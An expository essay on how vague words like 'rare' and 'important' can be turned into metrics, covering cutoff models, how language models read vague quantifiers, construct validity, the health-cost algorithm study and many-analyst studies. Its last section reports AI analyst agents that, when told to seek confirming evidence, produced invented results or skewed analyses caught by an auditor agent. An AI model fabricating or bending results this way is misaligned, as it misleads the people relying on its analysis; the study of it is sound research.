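People also differ in where they draw the line. Pezzelle and Fernández imitated this by drawing *k* at random for each picture from a bell curve centred on 0.29, with a standard deviation of 0.066. Under that assumption, about 86 percent of speakers would call the £80 payment high, nearly all would call the £90 one high, and none would call the £30 one high. They chose the spread mainly to keep *k* below one half, so the 86 percent is only an illustration. It does show that speakers may disagree about items near the cutoff, which a yes-or-no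 flag leaves out.

### How a listener can infer a cutoff

The range rule describes where people draw the line but doesn't explain why. Bayesian accounts try to explain it by treating the cutoff as one more thing the listener doesn't know. The listener starts with probabilities for the person's height and for the cutoff, and revises both on hearing the word *tall*.

Égré and Spector work through a simple case. Heights run from 150 to 200 cm in steps of 5, which gives eleven heights, numbered from 0 to *n* = 10. At first every height is equally likely, and so is every cutoff. After hearing "Gloria is tall", the listener gives height number *k* the probability

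Pr(*x* = *k* | tall) = 2(*k* + 1) / ((*n* + 1)(*n* + 2))

The formula comes from counting the combinations of height and cutoff that make the sentence true. If Gloria is 150 cm, the sentence is true for only one cutoff, 150. If she is 155 cm, it is true for two, and so on up to eleven cutoffs for 200 cm. That makes 66 combinations. The probability that she is 150 cm therefore falls from 1/11, or 9.1 percent, to 1/66, or 1.5 percent. The probability of 175 cm stays at 9.1 percent, and that of 200 cm rises to 11/66, or 16.7 percent. The probability that Gloria is at least 180 cm rises from 45 to 68 percent.

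The listener has learned something about Gloria without settling on any cutoff. Égré and Spector also prove that the shift towards greater heights doesn't depend on the starting probabilities. They use the model to answer Lipman's proof that vague language never does better than sharp language. Lipman counts a word as vague if speakers vary in whether they use it for the same thing. Égré and Spector object that someone who calls squares "rectangles" half the time and "rhombuses" the other half would then be speaking vaguely, although both words have exact definitions. In their view, a word is vague because its meaning includes a number that isn't fixed. If that is right, an assistant cannot find the cutoff by analysing the word more closely.

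The same counting gives a poor answer about the cutoff itself. A cutoff of 150 cm is compatible with all eleven heights and one of 200 cm with only one, so the most probable cutoff is 150, which would make everyone tall. Daniel Lassiter and Noah Goodman avoid this by having the listener also consider why the speaker bothered to use the word. Linglib, an online library of linguistic models, gives their formula as

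*P*(*s*, *θ* | *u*) ∝ *P*<sub>S</sub>(*u* | *s*, *θ*) × *P*(*s*) × *P*(*θ*)

Here *s* is the person's actual height, *θ* is the cutoff and *u* is what the speaker said. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The new term, *P*<sub>S</sub>, is the probability that a speaker would say *tall* about someone of height *s* if the cutoff were *θ*. Speaking takes some effort, so a speaker has little reason to say *tall* if the cutoff is so low that the word is true of everybody. If the cutoff is extremely high, the speaker will seldom meet anyone the word applies to. The most probable cutoff is therefore somewhere in between.

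A simplified version with the ten payments shows how this works. A speaker has one payment in mind, each equally likely, and either says "it was high" or says nothing. If the cutoff makes *m* of the ten payments high, the word narrows ten possibilities down to *m*. For a payment that qualifies, let the odds that the speaker says the word be

(10/*m*)<sup>α</sup> × e<sup>−α*c*</sup>

where *c* is the cost of speaking and α measures how reliably the speaker picks the more useful option. With α = 4 and *c* = 1, the listener ends up with these probabilities for the cutoff:

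| Payments that count as high | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of that cutoff | 10% | 19% | 21% | 17% | 12% | 2% |

The most likely cutoff is £80, which makes three payments high. Halving the penalty for speaking lowers it to £25, which makes five payments high. The account explains why people avoid useless cutoffs at either extreme, but an assistant that used it would need two arbitrary settings instead of one arbitrary cutoff. Someone still has to choose those settings, usually by fitting them to people's behaviour.

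### How language models' cutoffs compare with people's

Researchers can measure which numbers a language model associates with words such as *tall* or *many*, even though the model has no built-in rule for them. Lipkin, Wong and colleagues (2023) did this in *Evaluating statistical language models as pragmatic reasoners* with code-davinci-002, an OpenAI model for writing code. They described a tug-of-war game in which players' strength averages 50, with a standard deviation of 20. Then they gave the model sentences such as "Jack is strong" and calculated how likely it was to translate each one into code with each cutoff from 0 to 100, in steps of 10. Sixty people used a slider to set cutoffs for the same sentences.

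For *strong* and variations such as *very strong*, the model's cutoffs were spread much like people's. It also handled comparison groups well. When the game had beginner, intermediate and professional leagues with different averages, the model matched people on 17 of 18 sentences, even when the sentence said "someone new to the game" instead of "beginner". It did badly on *weak* and *not strong*, tending to set the cutoff too high, and matched people on only half of the sentences with *not weak*. These results slightly overstate how well the model matches people, because the researchers used people's answers to other sentences to adjust how widely its probabilities spread.

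Wong and colleagues collected 20,300 ratings from 203 people of how well phrases such as "a few birds" and "many birds" fitted 1,089 photographs. They compared these ratings with the probabilities that five models gave to the same phrases. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, the best model reached 0.52 for *many* and 0.54 for *a lot of*, and no model did better than 0.34 for *few*. When they instead asked the models to rate the phrases from 0 to 100, most of the ratings were at or near the ends of the scale and had little relation to the probabilities. So the way a model uses a word can be a poor predictor of how it will judge someone else's use of that word.

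Montero, Moskvina and colleagues (2025), in *Quantification and object perception in Multimodal Large Language Models*, asked 240 speakers of six languages to describe pictures of squares and circles with *a few*, *some*, *many* or *most*, and gave five models the same task. The two models that reason at length before answering, o4-mini and GLM-4.6V, put the words in roughly the right order but used them for different amounts than people did. The middle half of people's uses of *many* ranged from 40 to 80 percent of the objects, compared with 30 to 50 percent for these models. People used *most* more often for 91 to 100 percent than for any other range, while these models used it most often for somewhere between 51 and 70 percent. GPT-4o, which does not reason first, sometimes wrongly used *most* for less than half.

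If a model also reads *most* that way in a request, the effect could be large. If a user asks it to flag customers who paid "most" of their bills late, it might include someone who was late with six out of ten when the user was thinking of nine. Six out of ten fits the definition of *most*, so the user would find no error in the code.

Newer models show a similar pattern with words for probability. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to put a number from 0 to 100 on eleven expressions. They compared the answers with averages from twenty older studies of people. The models ranked the expressions as people do and agreed with them almost perfectly on *impossible*, *even chance* and *certain*. For most of the words in between, the models gave higher numbers than people did. The largest gap was for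 *possible*, which the models put at about 51 and people at about 37, but people also disagree with each other about that word. Some read it as close to zero and others as about fifty.

Petridis and colleagues also tested whether each model was consistent with itself. They gave it a number, asked for a word that described it, and later asked what number that word meant. On average, GPT-5.5's answer was within 4.5 points of the original number and Claude Haiku 4.5's was within 15. Llama 3 8B, a small older model, was off by 27.7 points, worse than if it had always answered 50. The inconsistency that Wong and colleagues found may be shrinking in the largest models, although the two studies tested different words.

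*Knowing Which, Not How Much* (2026) suggests that models get the order right and the amounts wrong because people's writing contains far more comparisons than measurements. It tested seven commercial models on the positions of Japanese and South Korean political parties on a numerical scale. The models did two and a half times as well as the best fixed answer when putting four parties in order, but worse than a fixed answer when placing one party on the scale. When given the actual values, they placed the parties almost perfectly, so their errors came from lacking the numbers rather than from misreading the scale. If the same is true for birds, a model may correctly rank waxwings as rarer than pheasants but get wrong what share of checklists either appears on. It would then do better to read the data before choosing a cutoff than to rely on memory.

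However, the data a model reads can also affect its answer. Tabach's experiment with *slightly*, *considerably* and similar words also varied the starting value given to Claude Haiku 4.5. Strong words led to shares about 40 percentage points higher than weak words did when the current share of working time was 0 or 5 percent, but only 5 points higher when it was 50 percent. Across all the starting values, the model's answers depended far more on the current number than on the word. Some of this is sensible, since there is less room to increase a share that is already large.

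These experiments suggest only that current models will seldom confuse *rare* with *common* but may choose a different cutoff than the user would. None of the experiments had a model set a cutoff for *rare* or *unusual* in a user's own records.

### What *rare* means in medicine

In some fields an authority has already fixed the cutoff. Leaflets for medicines in the European Union describe how often side effects occur with five terms:

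| Term | Patients affected |
|---|---|
| Very common | at least 1 in 10 |
| Common | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |
| Uncommon | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
| Rare | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| Very rare | fewer than 1 in 10,000 |

These cutoffs are easy to check because they are the same for every medicine and every side effect. But this kind of rule fitted people's use of *tall* worst in Schmidt and colleagues' experiment, and ordinary speakers use *rare* very differently from the European scale. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, combined psychological studies of what people mean by 115 expressions of probability. The average for *rare*, from 187 ratings, was 7 percent, and a side effect that affects 7 percent of patients counts as *common* on the European scale.

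A leaflet correctly calls a side effect *rare* if it occurs in 1 of every 2,000 patients, but a reader who takes *rare* to mean 7 percent would expect 140 cases among 2,000 patients. The ratings concerned probability in general, so people may well think of a smaller number when they read about medicines. But even the top of the official band for *rare* is 0.1 percent, a seventieth of the average rating. The reader in this example would worry too much. Petridis and colleagues warn that readers may worry too little when a model writes that side effects are *unlikely*, because the model tends to mean a higher probability than the reader understands.

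*Rare* has a different official meaning when it describes a disease. European Union law sets the limit at 5 people in 10,000, and US law at fewer than 200,000 people in the country. Both definitions help decide which drug developers qualify for special incentives. With a US population of about 340 million, the American limit is nearly 6 in 10,000. A disease that affects 5.5 people in 10,000 in both places is rare in the United States, where about 187,000 people have it, but not in the European Union. Because the American limit is a count, it becomes stricter as the population grows. In the mid-1980s, with about 240 million Americans, it was equivalent to more than 8 in 10,000.

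The two European definitions also differ from each other. A side effect that affects 1 patient in 1,500 is rare, but a disease that affects 1 person in 1,500 is too common to qualify. An assistant looking up an official cutoff for *rare* must therefore determine whether the user's table lists diseases or side effects, and in which country.

The model also has to determine whether the user wants the official meaning. A pharmacist who asks for the rare side effects in a table probably does, but a patient who asks for the same thing probably wants every side effect that seldom happens. The official category would leave out the least common ones, because those are classed as *very rare*.

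## Testing whether the metric fits the word

A program that runs may still measure the wrong thing. Psychologists have the same problem with tests of intelligence or anxiety, because they cannot observe these traits directly and compare them with the scores. They use the term construct validity for how well a metric captures the concept, or construct, it is meant to measure.

In a classic 1955 paper, Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl argued that no single observation can show that a test measures anxiety. They proposed judging the test by a web of expected relationships, which they called a nomological network. For instance, there is more reason to trust an anxiety test if people score higher just before an operation than a month after it, and more still if their scores fall when a treatment works.

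Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, argued that validity belongs to the interpretation of a score rather than to the test. For example, the share of outings in the bird log suits one meaning of *rare* but not another. Messick also brought the different kinds of evidence together under construct validity and included the consequences of using a test. Specialists still disagree about how to use the word *validity* (Newton and Shaw, 2015, *Disagreement over the best way to use the word 'validity'*).

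Messick describes two ways a measure can go wrong, and thinks every assessment suffers from both to some degree. Construct underrepresentation means the measure leaves out part of what it is meant to measure. Construct-irrelevant variance means the scores also depend on something else. A history test with long, difficult questions has the second fault if it gives low marks to pupils who know the history but read poorly.

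### The step between the word and the formula

Adcock and Collier (2001), in *Measurement Validity*, set out the four levels that the bird page illustrated earlier. For *important* emails, they might look like this:

| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Background concept | Urgency, money, a sender who matters and so on |
| Systematized concept | "The user would regret not reading this email within a day" |
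| Indicator | 0.5 × *r* + 0.5 × *d*, where *r* is the share of the sender's emails she has answered and *d* is the urgency of any deadline |
| Scores | Sister's holiday news 0.45, colleague's request 0.60, tax notice 0.55 |

An assistant that writes the formula straight away skips the second row, the systematized concept, as it did for the bird page. Adcock and Collier call a measurement valid when its scores reflect that concept, so without the concept the assistant has nothing definite to test its formula against.

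That definition takes only a moment to write, and it already limits the weight *w*. The user would surely regret missing the tax office's final notice more than missing her sister's holiday news. The notice scores 1 − 0.9*w* and the holiday news scores 0.9*w*, so any weight above about 0.56 puts them in the wrong order. This rules out a weight of 0.7, which looked as reasonable as any other without the definition.

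### Seven checks on an email metric

Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity into seven kinds. The user or the assistant could turn each one into a check on the email formula.

| Kind of validity | Question | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the results look plausible? | Read the twenty highest-scoring emails and the twenty lowest |
| Content | Does the metric cover every part of the construct? | List the reasons an email could matter and see which of them affect the score |
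| Convergent | Does it agree with other measures of the construct? | Have the user mark a sample by hand and compare |
| Discriminant | Does it track a different construct instead? | Score some emails that are urgent but unimportant |
| Predictive | Does it predict things that should go with the construct? | See whether she later searches for the high-scoring emails |
| Hypothesis | Does it support what people already know about the construct? | Compare the average scores of her manager's emails and of newsletters |
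| Consequential | What happens when people rely on it? | After a month, see which senders she has stopped answering |

*Validating LLMs in social science* (Desai, Card and Jacobs, 2026) has a similar list of questions for researchers who use language models to label texts. The list covers every row except the last.

The email formula fails the content check. Suppose a hospital sends the user her test results, with no deadline, from an address she has never received email from. Both *r* and *d* are zero, so the email scores zero whatever the weight. To fix this, the assistant has to add another input to the formula, such as the subject of the email. The formula also fails the discriminant check. A shop's "offer ends tonight" email gets the highest possible urgency, so at equal weights it scores 0.50 even if she has never replied to the shop, which ranks it above her sister's email.

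The convergent check needs some care with the arithmetic. Suppose the user marks 100 emails and calls 10 of them important. A rule that flags 10 emails, 5 of them correctly, agrees with her on 90 of the 100. A rule that never flags anything also agrees with her on 90. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>)

Here *p*<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement, 0.9 for both rules, and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the agreement expected if the rule flagged the same number of emails at random. For the first rule, *p*<sub>e</sub> is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, so kappa is 0.44. For the rule that flags nothing, *p*<sub>e</sub> is 0.9, so kappa is zero.

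The size of the sample matters too. Desai and colleagues found a study that had checked its labels on 50 posts out of 68,000. If 2 percent of the posts belonged to the category of interest, a random sample of 50 would contain one such post on average.

For the predictive check, testing whether high-scoring emails get more replies would be circular, because the formula already includes her past replies. She should also run the check before the program starts highlighting emails, since she will probably open a highlighted email whether or not it matters.

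A formula can pass the first six checks when the user installs it and still do harm later. Suppose she has answered 90 of her sister's 100 emails, so *r* is 0.9. The program doesn't flag the next 50, and she doesn't notice or answer them. Her reply rate falls to 90 out of 150, or 0.6. With equal weights, the score for her sister's news drops from 0.45 to 0.30. The program lowered the score by not flagging the emails, and only a check on consequences would reveal this.

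### Health costs as a proxy for health needs

The healthcare algorithm that Zhang and Coston mention shows how a metric can look good on several of these checks and still fail. Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs more appointments and extra attention from nurses. The programmes are expensive, so they use commercial algorithms to choose the patients. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year.

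Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, had unusually full access to one of the most widely used of these algorithms. They obtained its scores for primary-care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015, the data behind those scores, and data on the patients' later health and costs. The main sample had 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients. Each year, the algorithm used the previous year's insurance claims, which covered age, diagnoses, medicines and costs but not race. For the programme, the hospital automatically identified patients with scores at or above the 97th percentile and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

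The construct was the need for care, but the algorithm predicted the patient's total medical cost in the coming year. In Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, Obermeyer explained that cost is an appealing proxy because it sums up many health needs efficiently, is available in many data sets, and requires no data cleaning.

The researchers asked whether a given score meant the same thing for both groups. Let *R* be the score, *Y* an outcome, and *B* and *W* the Black and white patients. The score is unbiased for that outcome if, at every level of *R*,

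E[*Y* | *R*, *W*] = E[*Y* | *R*, *B*].

Black and white patients with the same score had roughly the same costs, but their health differed greatly. At the median score, costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia among Black patients at the same score.

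The two results fit together because Black patients cost $1,801 less a year on average than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the sample had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues cite research on other reasons people may get less care, including transport, the demands of work and children, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors. The algorithm therefore predicted how much care people would receive rather than how much they needed. In a simulation, the researchers replaced healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until Black and white patients at the cutoff were equally healthy. This raised the share of Black patients in the automatically identified group from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

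They then trained three new algorithms on the hospital's data in the same way, changing only the outcome each one predicted. "Avoidable" costs are those from emergency visits and hospital stays. The table shows the patients each algorithm placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| Outcome to predict | Their share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients among them |
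|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The three algorithms are fairly similar in predictive accuracy by the usual standards, and a developer could defend any of them on that basis. But the third puts nearly twice as many Black patients in the top group as the first.

Doctors made the final decisions, but they corrected only a little of this disparity. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 percent were Black. That share would have been 18.3 percent if the hospital had picked at random among people with similar scores, and 29.2 percent if it had picked the patients with the worst predicted health.

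When the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. At the same risk scores, Black patients in that data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The researchers and the manufacturer then kept the data and the training method but replaced future cost with an index that combined predicted cost and predicted health. The difference fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84 percent.

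A convergent check on the whole population would have missed the problem, because sicker people do cost more on average. The researchers found it by comparing the proxy with a separate measure of health in each group. An assistant could check the email formula in a similar way, by reporting how well the formula matches the user's judgments for new senders and familiar ones separately.

Health systems still use predicted cost to choose patients for care programmes. UCLA Health began doing so in December 2024 for patients on Medicare Advantage, a form of insurance mainly for older Americans, and planned to evaluate the programme with a randomized study. The programme aims to reduce how much care people use, so predicted cost may suit it better than it suits a programme for the sickest patients. By Messick's reasoning, a health system has to justify the metric again for each use.

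### When the model's own reading is the metric

A semantic filter has a model read each email and decide whether it is important, so there is no *r*, *d* or *w* to inspect. People who rely on the model's labels usually defend them by showing either that the model gives the same labels when they run it again or that its labels match those of human readers.

The first kind of evidence concerns reliability. In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) explain Adcock and Collier's distinction between random and systematic errors. Repeating a measurement exposes random errors, because they make the results disagree, but it cannot expose systematic errors, which recur every time. For example, a spam filter that flags every email with an exclamation mark is perfectly reliable, even if many of the emails it flags aren't spam.

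In *Reproducibility is not construct validity*, Batzdorfer and Santagiustina (2026) tested whether a model's consistent ratings also measured what they were meant to measure. They used the European Commission's public consultation on its AI law, in which 348 organizations and individuals had both submitted a text and answered a survey about their concerns. A large open model, Qwen3.5, rated each text from 0 to 5 on concern about safety, concern about rights and support for explainable AI. Across five runs, the ratings agreed at 0.994 or higher, on a scale where 1 means identical ratings. But their correlations with the same respondents' survey answers were only 0.03 for safety, 0.18 for rights and 0.10 for explainability.

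The ratings also did badly on the discriminant check. The model's rating for rights correlated almost as strongly with the survey answers about explainability (0.16) as with those about rights. The gap between text and survey also depended on who was writing. Relative to their survey answers, business associations expressed much more concern in their public texts, while public authorities expressed less.

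Part of the mismatch comes from the wording. The model's instructions asked whether the text talked about safety risks, whereas the survey asked how concerned the respondent was. Nearly everyone who mentions safety in such a text expresses concern about it, so the ratings could not separate mild worry from strong worry. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina also point out that the survey is not the truth about what people think. The study covers one model and one consultation, and it doesn't establish how well models could do with a better question. It does show that a model can repeat its ratings almost perfectly even when they have almost no relation to what they were meant to measure. An email filter could have the same fault if it checked whether an email mentions something serious when the user wanted to know how much the email matters to her.

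### Why matching human labels is not enough

Agreement with people is better evidence than repetition, but Pita (2026) argues in *Correct Codes for the Wrong Reasons?* that it doesn't establish validity. A model can reach the right label through a shortcut, a feature of the text that often accompanies the construct but isn't part of it.

People can take the same shortcut. Pita cites a study by Matz and colleagues, in which ChatGPT and human raters judged attraction from transcripts of speed dates. The researchers knew which pairs had exchanged contact details afterwards. The model's ratings correlated with the human ones at 0.21 to 0.35, but the ratings correlated with the exchange of contact details at only about 0.12. Both the model and the people treated negative words as signs of rejection, although in these conversations such words weakly predicted attraction.

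Shortcuts can also create a false finding. In another study that Pita discusses, Ashwin and colleagues had four models label 2,407 interviews with Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts, using nineteen categories that sociologists had developed. In ten categories, the models' errors depended on who was speaking. For low educational ambition, the errors differed so much between refugees and hosts, and between parents of sons and parents of daughters, that they could reverse the direction of a relationship in the data. A model trained on the sociologists' own labels showed such errors in only one category, so the task was not too hard.

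Rewording the instructions can change what a model measures. Several studies used versions of GPT-4 to find comments that appealed to *authority*, one of the categories in a theory of moral values. When asked about each category separately, GPT-4 found about 15% of the comments that people had labelled as authority. When given all the categories at once, it applied the label far too often, and fewer than one in five of those labels were right. The wording made little difference for *care*, the category it handled best. These are old models, and current ones may well be steadier. Pita's objection would still apply even if the scores improved, because scores don't show how the model arrived at each label.

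A metric that relies on a shortcut can label texts correctly and still fail when the texts change. Pita describes an experiment in which McCoy and colleagues trained language models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The models did so partly by checking whether the two sentences shared most of their words. On test sentences built to defeat this shortcut, the models scored below 10 percent, while guessing would have scored 50 and people scored 97. Similarly, an email filter that has learned to treat formal language as important may match the user's judgment for months, then fail when she changes jobs and all her email becomes formal. An assistant could look for such faults in the same way, by writing test emails that the likely shortcut and the real meaning would label differently.

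Pita proposes a remedy called grain calibration, which splits the construct into parts. The model judges each part separately and quotes the words that support its answer, and a stated rule combines the answers. For *important*, the parts might be whether the email requires the user to do something, whether ignoring it would have bad consequences for her, and whether a person wrote it to her individually. The rule might flag an email if the first two are true. If a label was wrong, she could then see which part had caused the error. The model could still take a shortcut on any part, so the method makes errors easier to locate but doesn't guarantee that the answers are sound.

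The human labels may themselves be poor. Chehbouni and colleagues looked at how researchers use a well-known collection of summaries that people had graded for *fluency*, among other qualities. The original graders compared five summaries at a time, scored each from 1 to 5, and considered whether each sentence was grammatical and well written. Of three later papers that had models grade fluency, one gave no definition, one gave its own, and one used the original definition but confused poor fluency with a speech disorder. Some also used different scales. If a model's grades match the human ones under these conditions, it is hard to say what quality both sets of grades measure.

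### How carefully researchers check their labels

Social scientists have more training in measurement than most people who use an AI assistant, but Desai and colleagues found that many of them do very little to check their measurements. Of the 2,143 papers in the study, published in eight leading journals between 2022 and September 2025, 27 used a language model to measure a social concept. In 29 of the 50 measurement tasks in these papers, the researchers gave the model only a word or short phrase for the concept. One prompt asked whether a post was "offensive" without defining the word.

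The researchers reported no validation for 8 of the 50 tasks. For more than three quarters, they used a convergent check, which compares the model's labels with another set of labels. Most who reported any validation used only one kind. Sometimes they compared the model's labels with those from an older automatic tool that nobody had tested on that task, so agreement proved little.

Desai and colleagues think a definition is valuable mainly because researchers can check a model's labels against it. They do not simply recommend putting longer definitions into prompts, and they cite research by Halterman and Keith, who found that a detailed definition sometimes makes the labels worse. People who label texts together can discuss their disagreements and reach a shared understanding of the word, whereas a model's interpretation belongs to no identifiable group of people.

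AI researchers have similar habits when they test models. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks, the standard tests of what language models can do. About 78 percent of the benchmarks had a definition of what they were meant to measure, such as *reasoning* or *harmlessness*, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53 percent had evidence of construct validity, meaning evidence that they measure what they are meant to.

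### How labels affect conclusions

People often want labels to answer a further question, such as whether clients send more important emails than colleagues do. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested how often a model's labels lead to the wrong answer to such questions. They took 37 labelling tasks from 21 published studies and had 18 models label the texts with various prompts, producing 13 million labels. They used these labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They treated the conclusions from human labels as correct.

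Let *L*(*c*) be 1 if a reasonable combination *c* of model, prompt and settings leads to the wrong conclusion, and 0 if it doesn't. The risk for a hypothesis is the average over all such combinations:

risk = E[*L*(*c*)]

If 6 of 20 reasonable combinations lead to the wrong conclusion, a researcher who picks one without knowing which is best has a 30 percent risk of being wrong. Across all the hypotheses, the risk was about 31 percent for the best models and 50 percent for the smallest. The models missed real differences more often than they produced false ones. The risk varied with the concept being measured, from about 5 percent for humour to more than 65 percent for political ideology with some models.

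Baumann and colleagues found no relation between how well people agreed on the labels and how risky the task was for a model. What mattered most was how close a finding was to the usual threshold for statistical significance. The error rate approached 70 percent near that threshold. The accuracy of the model's labels accounted for only 8 percent of the explained variation, and the choice of prompt for less than 1 percent.

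That last figure is an average, which can hide large changes in particular cases, so it is compatible with the *authority* example, in which rewording reversed the error. Someone who tries several models and prompts and keeps the result they like can exploit those cases. Baumann and colleagues could produce a false difference for 94 percent of the hypotheses where no difference existed, and could reverse the direction of 68 percent of the real differences.

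The study also tested ways to reduce the risk. Using 100 human labels and no model produced false differences about 10 percent of the time, compared with 30 to 40 percent for uncorrected mixes of human and model labels. Statistical corrections also reduced false differences, but made missing real ones much more common. A small set of labels from the user can therefore be more useful than a model's labels for the whole mailbox, at least when the main worry is finding a pattern that isn't there. The study used models available in 2025, so the exact percentages may no longer hold. It also took human labels as the correct answers, so the doubts about those labels apply to its results too.

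### Whether a vague word can have a correct measure

Someone could object that a vague word has no true measure for a metric to match. If Lipman's guess is right and the birdwatcher never had a number in mind, the one percent figure can't be right or wrong, and a validity check only compares one invented rule with another.

The physicist Percy Bridgman argued in 1927 that a concept means nothing more than the operations people use to measure it, a position known as operationalism. On this view, length measured with a ruler and length measured with a beam of light are strictly two different concepts. The four rules for *rare* would define four concepts, each correct by definition. This view has some appeal for software. If the assistant tells the birdwatcher exactly what the loop computes, she knows what the yellow rows show, and nobody has to argue about what rarity really is.

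A strict operationalist cannot explain how a user could object that a measure doesn't fit the word. When one of Setlur and Kumar's volunteers asked for *affordable* countries and objected that the result ignored inflation, the objection made sense, and it was an objection to the measure. An operationalist would have to say that the volunteer had switched to a different concept. In the hospital case, "health need" would mean predicted cost, and the manufacturer would have had nothing to correct. The problem is worse with semantic filters, because every combination of model and prompt would define its own *important*, so two models that labelled the same email differently would not be disagreeing.

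Messick, following Cronbach and Meehl, treats a score as one of many possible indicators of a construct, not as its definition, and the list of indicators is never complete. Validation therefore requires several indicators rather than a hidden true number, and they must support one another and fit what people already know, as the chronic conditions, blood tests and blood pressure readings did.

Even a vague word has many clear cases. The birdwatcher saw house sparrows on 96 of her 120 outings and waxwings on one. If she means birds she seldom sees, a rule that highlights the sparrow and leaves out the waxwing is wrong wherever she would set the cutoff. Clear cases like these can show that the assistant has chosen a bad quantity to measure or put the items in the wrong order, even though no cutoff is uniquely correct.

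Adcock and Collier's levels help with the rest of the objection because they separate choosing a definition from testing a metric against it. Jacobs and Wallach argue that disputes over the definition are usually disputes about values, and that people should conduct them openly instead of hiding them in the mathematics. The birdwatcher can choose a definition for her own page alone, but when a hospital or court uses a word like *fair*, the people the metric affects also have a claim to be heard.

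The objection is largely right about the cutoff itself. No check could show that one percent is a more accurate cutoff for *rare* than 1.2 percent. The birdwatcher may still have a good reason to prefer one of them, such as how many yellow rows she wants to look through.

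## How much the choice changes the answer

Different definitions of a word usually produce different lists, as the four rules for *rare* and the five cutoffs for *unusually high* payments did. But people often use a list to answer a further question, and that answer may be the same under every definition. If an accountant finds that unusual payments doubled last year under every reasonable definition of *unusual*, the exact cutoff hardly matters.

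### Twenty-nine teams and one question about referees

In the best-known test of this, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (*Many Analysts, One Data Set*, 2018) asked 29 teams of human analysts whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned players, a question BLADE later borrowed. The data covered 2,053 players from the top men's leagues of four countries and 3,147 referees. Each team chose its own method, received comments from other teams and could then revise its analysis.

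Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect, meaning one that chance alone would seldom produce, and nine did not. Their estimates, all expressed as odds ratios, ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, where 1 means no difference. The middle estimate was 1.31, meaning the odds of a red card were 31 percent higher for the darkest-skinned players than for the lightest-skinned. Between them, the teams adjusted for 21 different combinations of other factors, such as a player's position and height. The analysts' expertise, their prior beliefs and other analysts' ratings of their work did not readily explain why the results differed.

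The split between twenty and nine makes the disagreement look larger than it was. Two teams both estimated 1.28, but one calculated a margin of error from 1.04 to 1.57 and the other from 0.77 to 2.13. Only the first range excludes 1, so the first team is among the twenty and the second among the nine. The highest estimate, 2.93, had a margin of error from 0.11 to 78.66, so it is almost uninformative. No team found a significant effect in the opposite direction.

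The question also has at least two meanings. It could be about whether darker-skinned players receive more red cards, which a simple comparison would answer, or about whether referees punish them more harshly for the same behaviour. Answering the second version requires adjusting for position, because defenders may commit more serious fouls than strikers. Twenty teams adjusted for position, while three adjusted for nothing except the number of games. Some of the spread in results probably came from teams answering different questions.

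### AI analysts with a fixed target

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, repeated the exercise with AI agents and tried to remove that source of disagreement by telling every agent exactly which quantity to estimate. In the referee data, it was the difference in the probability of a red card between dark-skinned and light-skinned players, adjusted for other factors. The agents still chose which factors to adjust for, how to clean the data and which statistical model to use.

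The study had two other datasets. One came from a randomized trial of AI help for programmers, and the agents tested whether that help made coding tasks take longer. The other came from American election surveys, and the agents tested whether people who watch more television news have policy views that fit their declared ideology more closely. Bertran and colleagues used four models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two from the Qwen3 family, and gave each agent one of five personas:

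| Persona | Instruction |
|---|---|
| Standard | Neutral |
| Negative | The hypothesis is probably false |
| Positive | The hypothesis is true |
| Confirmation-seeking | Search for the strongest defensible evidence in favour |
| Strongly confirmation-seeking | Maximize the evidence in favour, by whatever means |

Of 4,946 runs, 3,303 passed an audit by another AI agent. The auditor read the full record of each run and rejected those with invented results, the wrong target or similar faults. Results still varied among the runs that passed. On television news, estimates ranged from negative to positive, depending on how many factors the agent doing the analysis adjusted for, which type of model it fitted, how it calculated the margin of error and how it combined the survey years.

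The persona greatly affected the conclusion. For television news, the share of runs that supported the hypothesis was 34 percentage points higher under the strongest confirmation-seeking instruction than under the sceptical one. For the programming trial, it was 66 points higher. Most of that gap came from telling the agent to look for support. Telling it only that the hypothesis was true or false made a modest difference. The audit rejected more than half of the confirmation-seeking runs and less than a quarter of the others, which narrowed the gap but did not close it.

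The researchers had decided in advance what to estimate, so these figures don't measure disagreement about that. In the bird log example, this would be like telling every agent to measure rarity by the share of outings and letting it decide only how to treat duplicate entries and incomplete dates. A real request for *rare* birds also leaves the agent to choose the measure, so the results could vary more.

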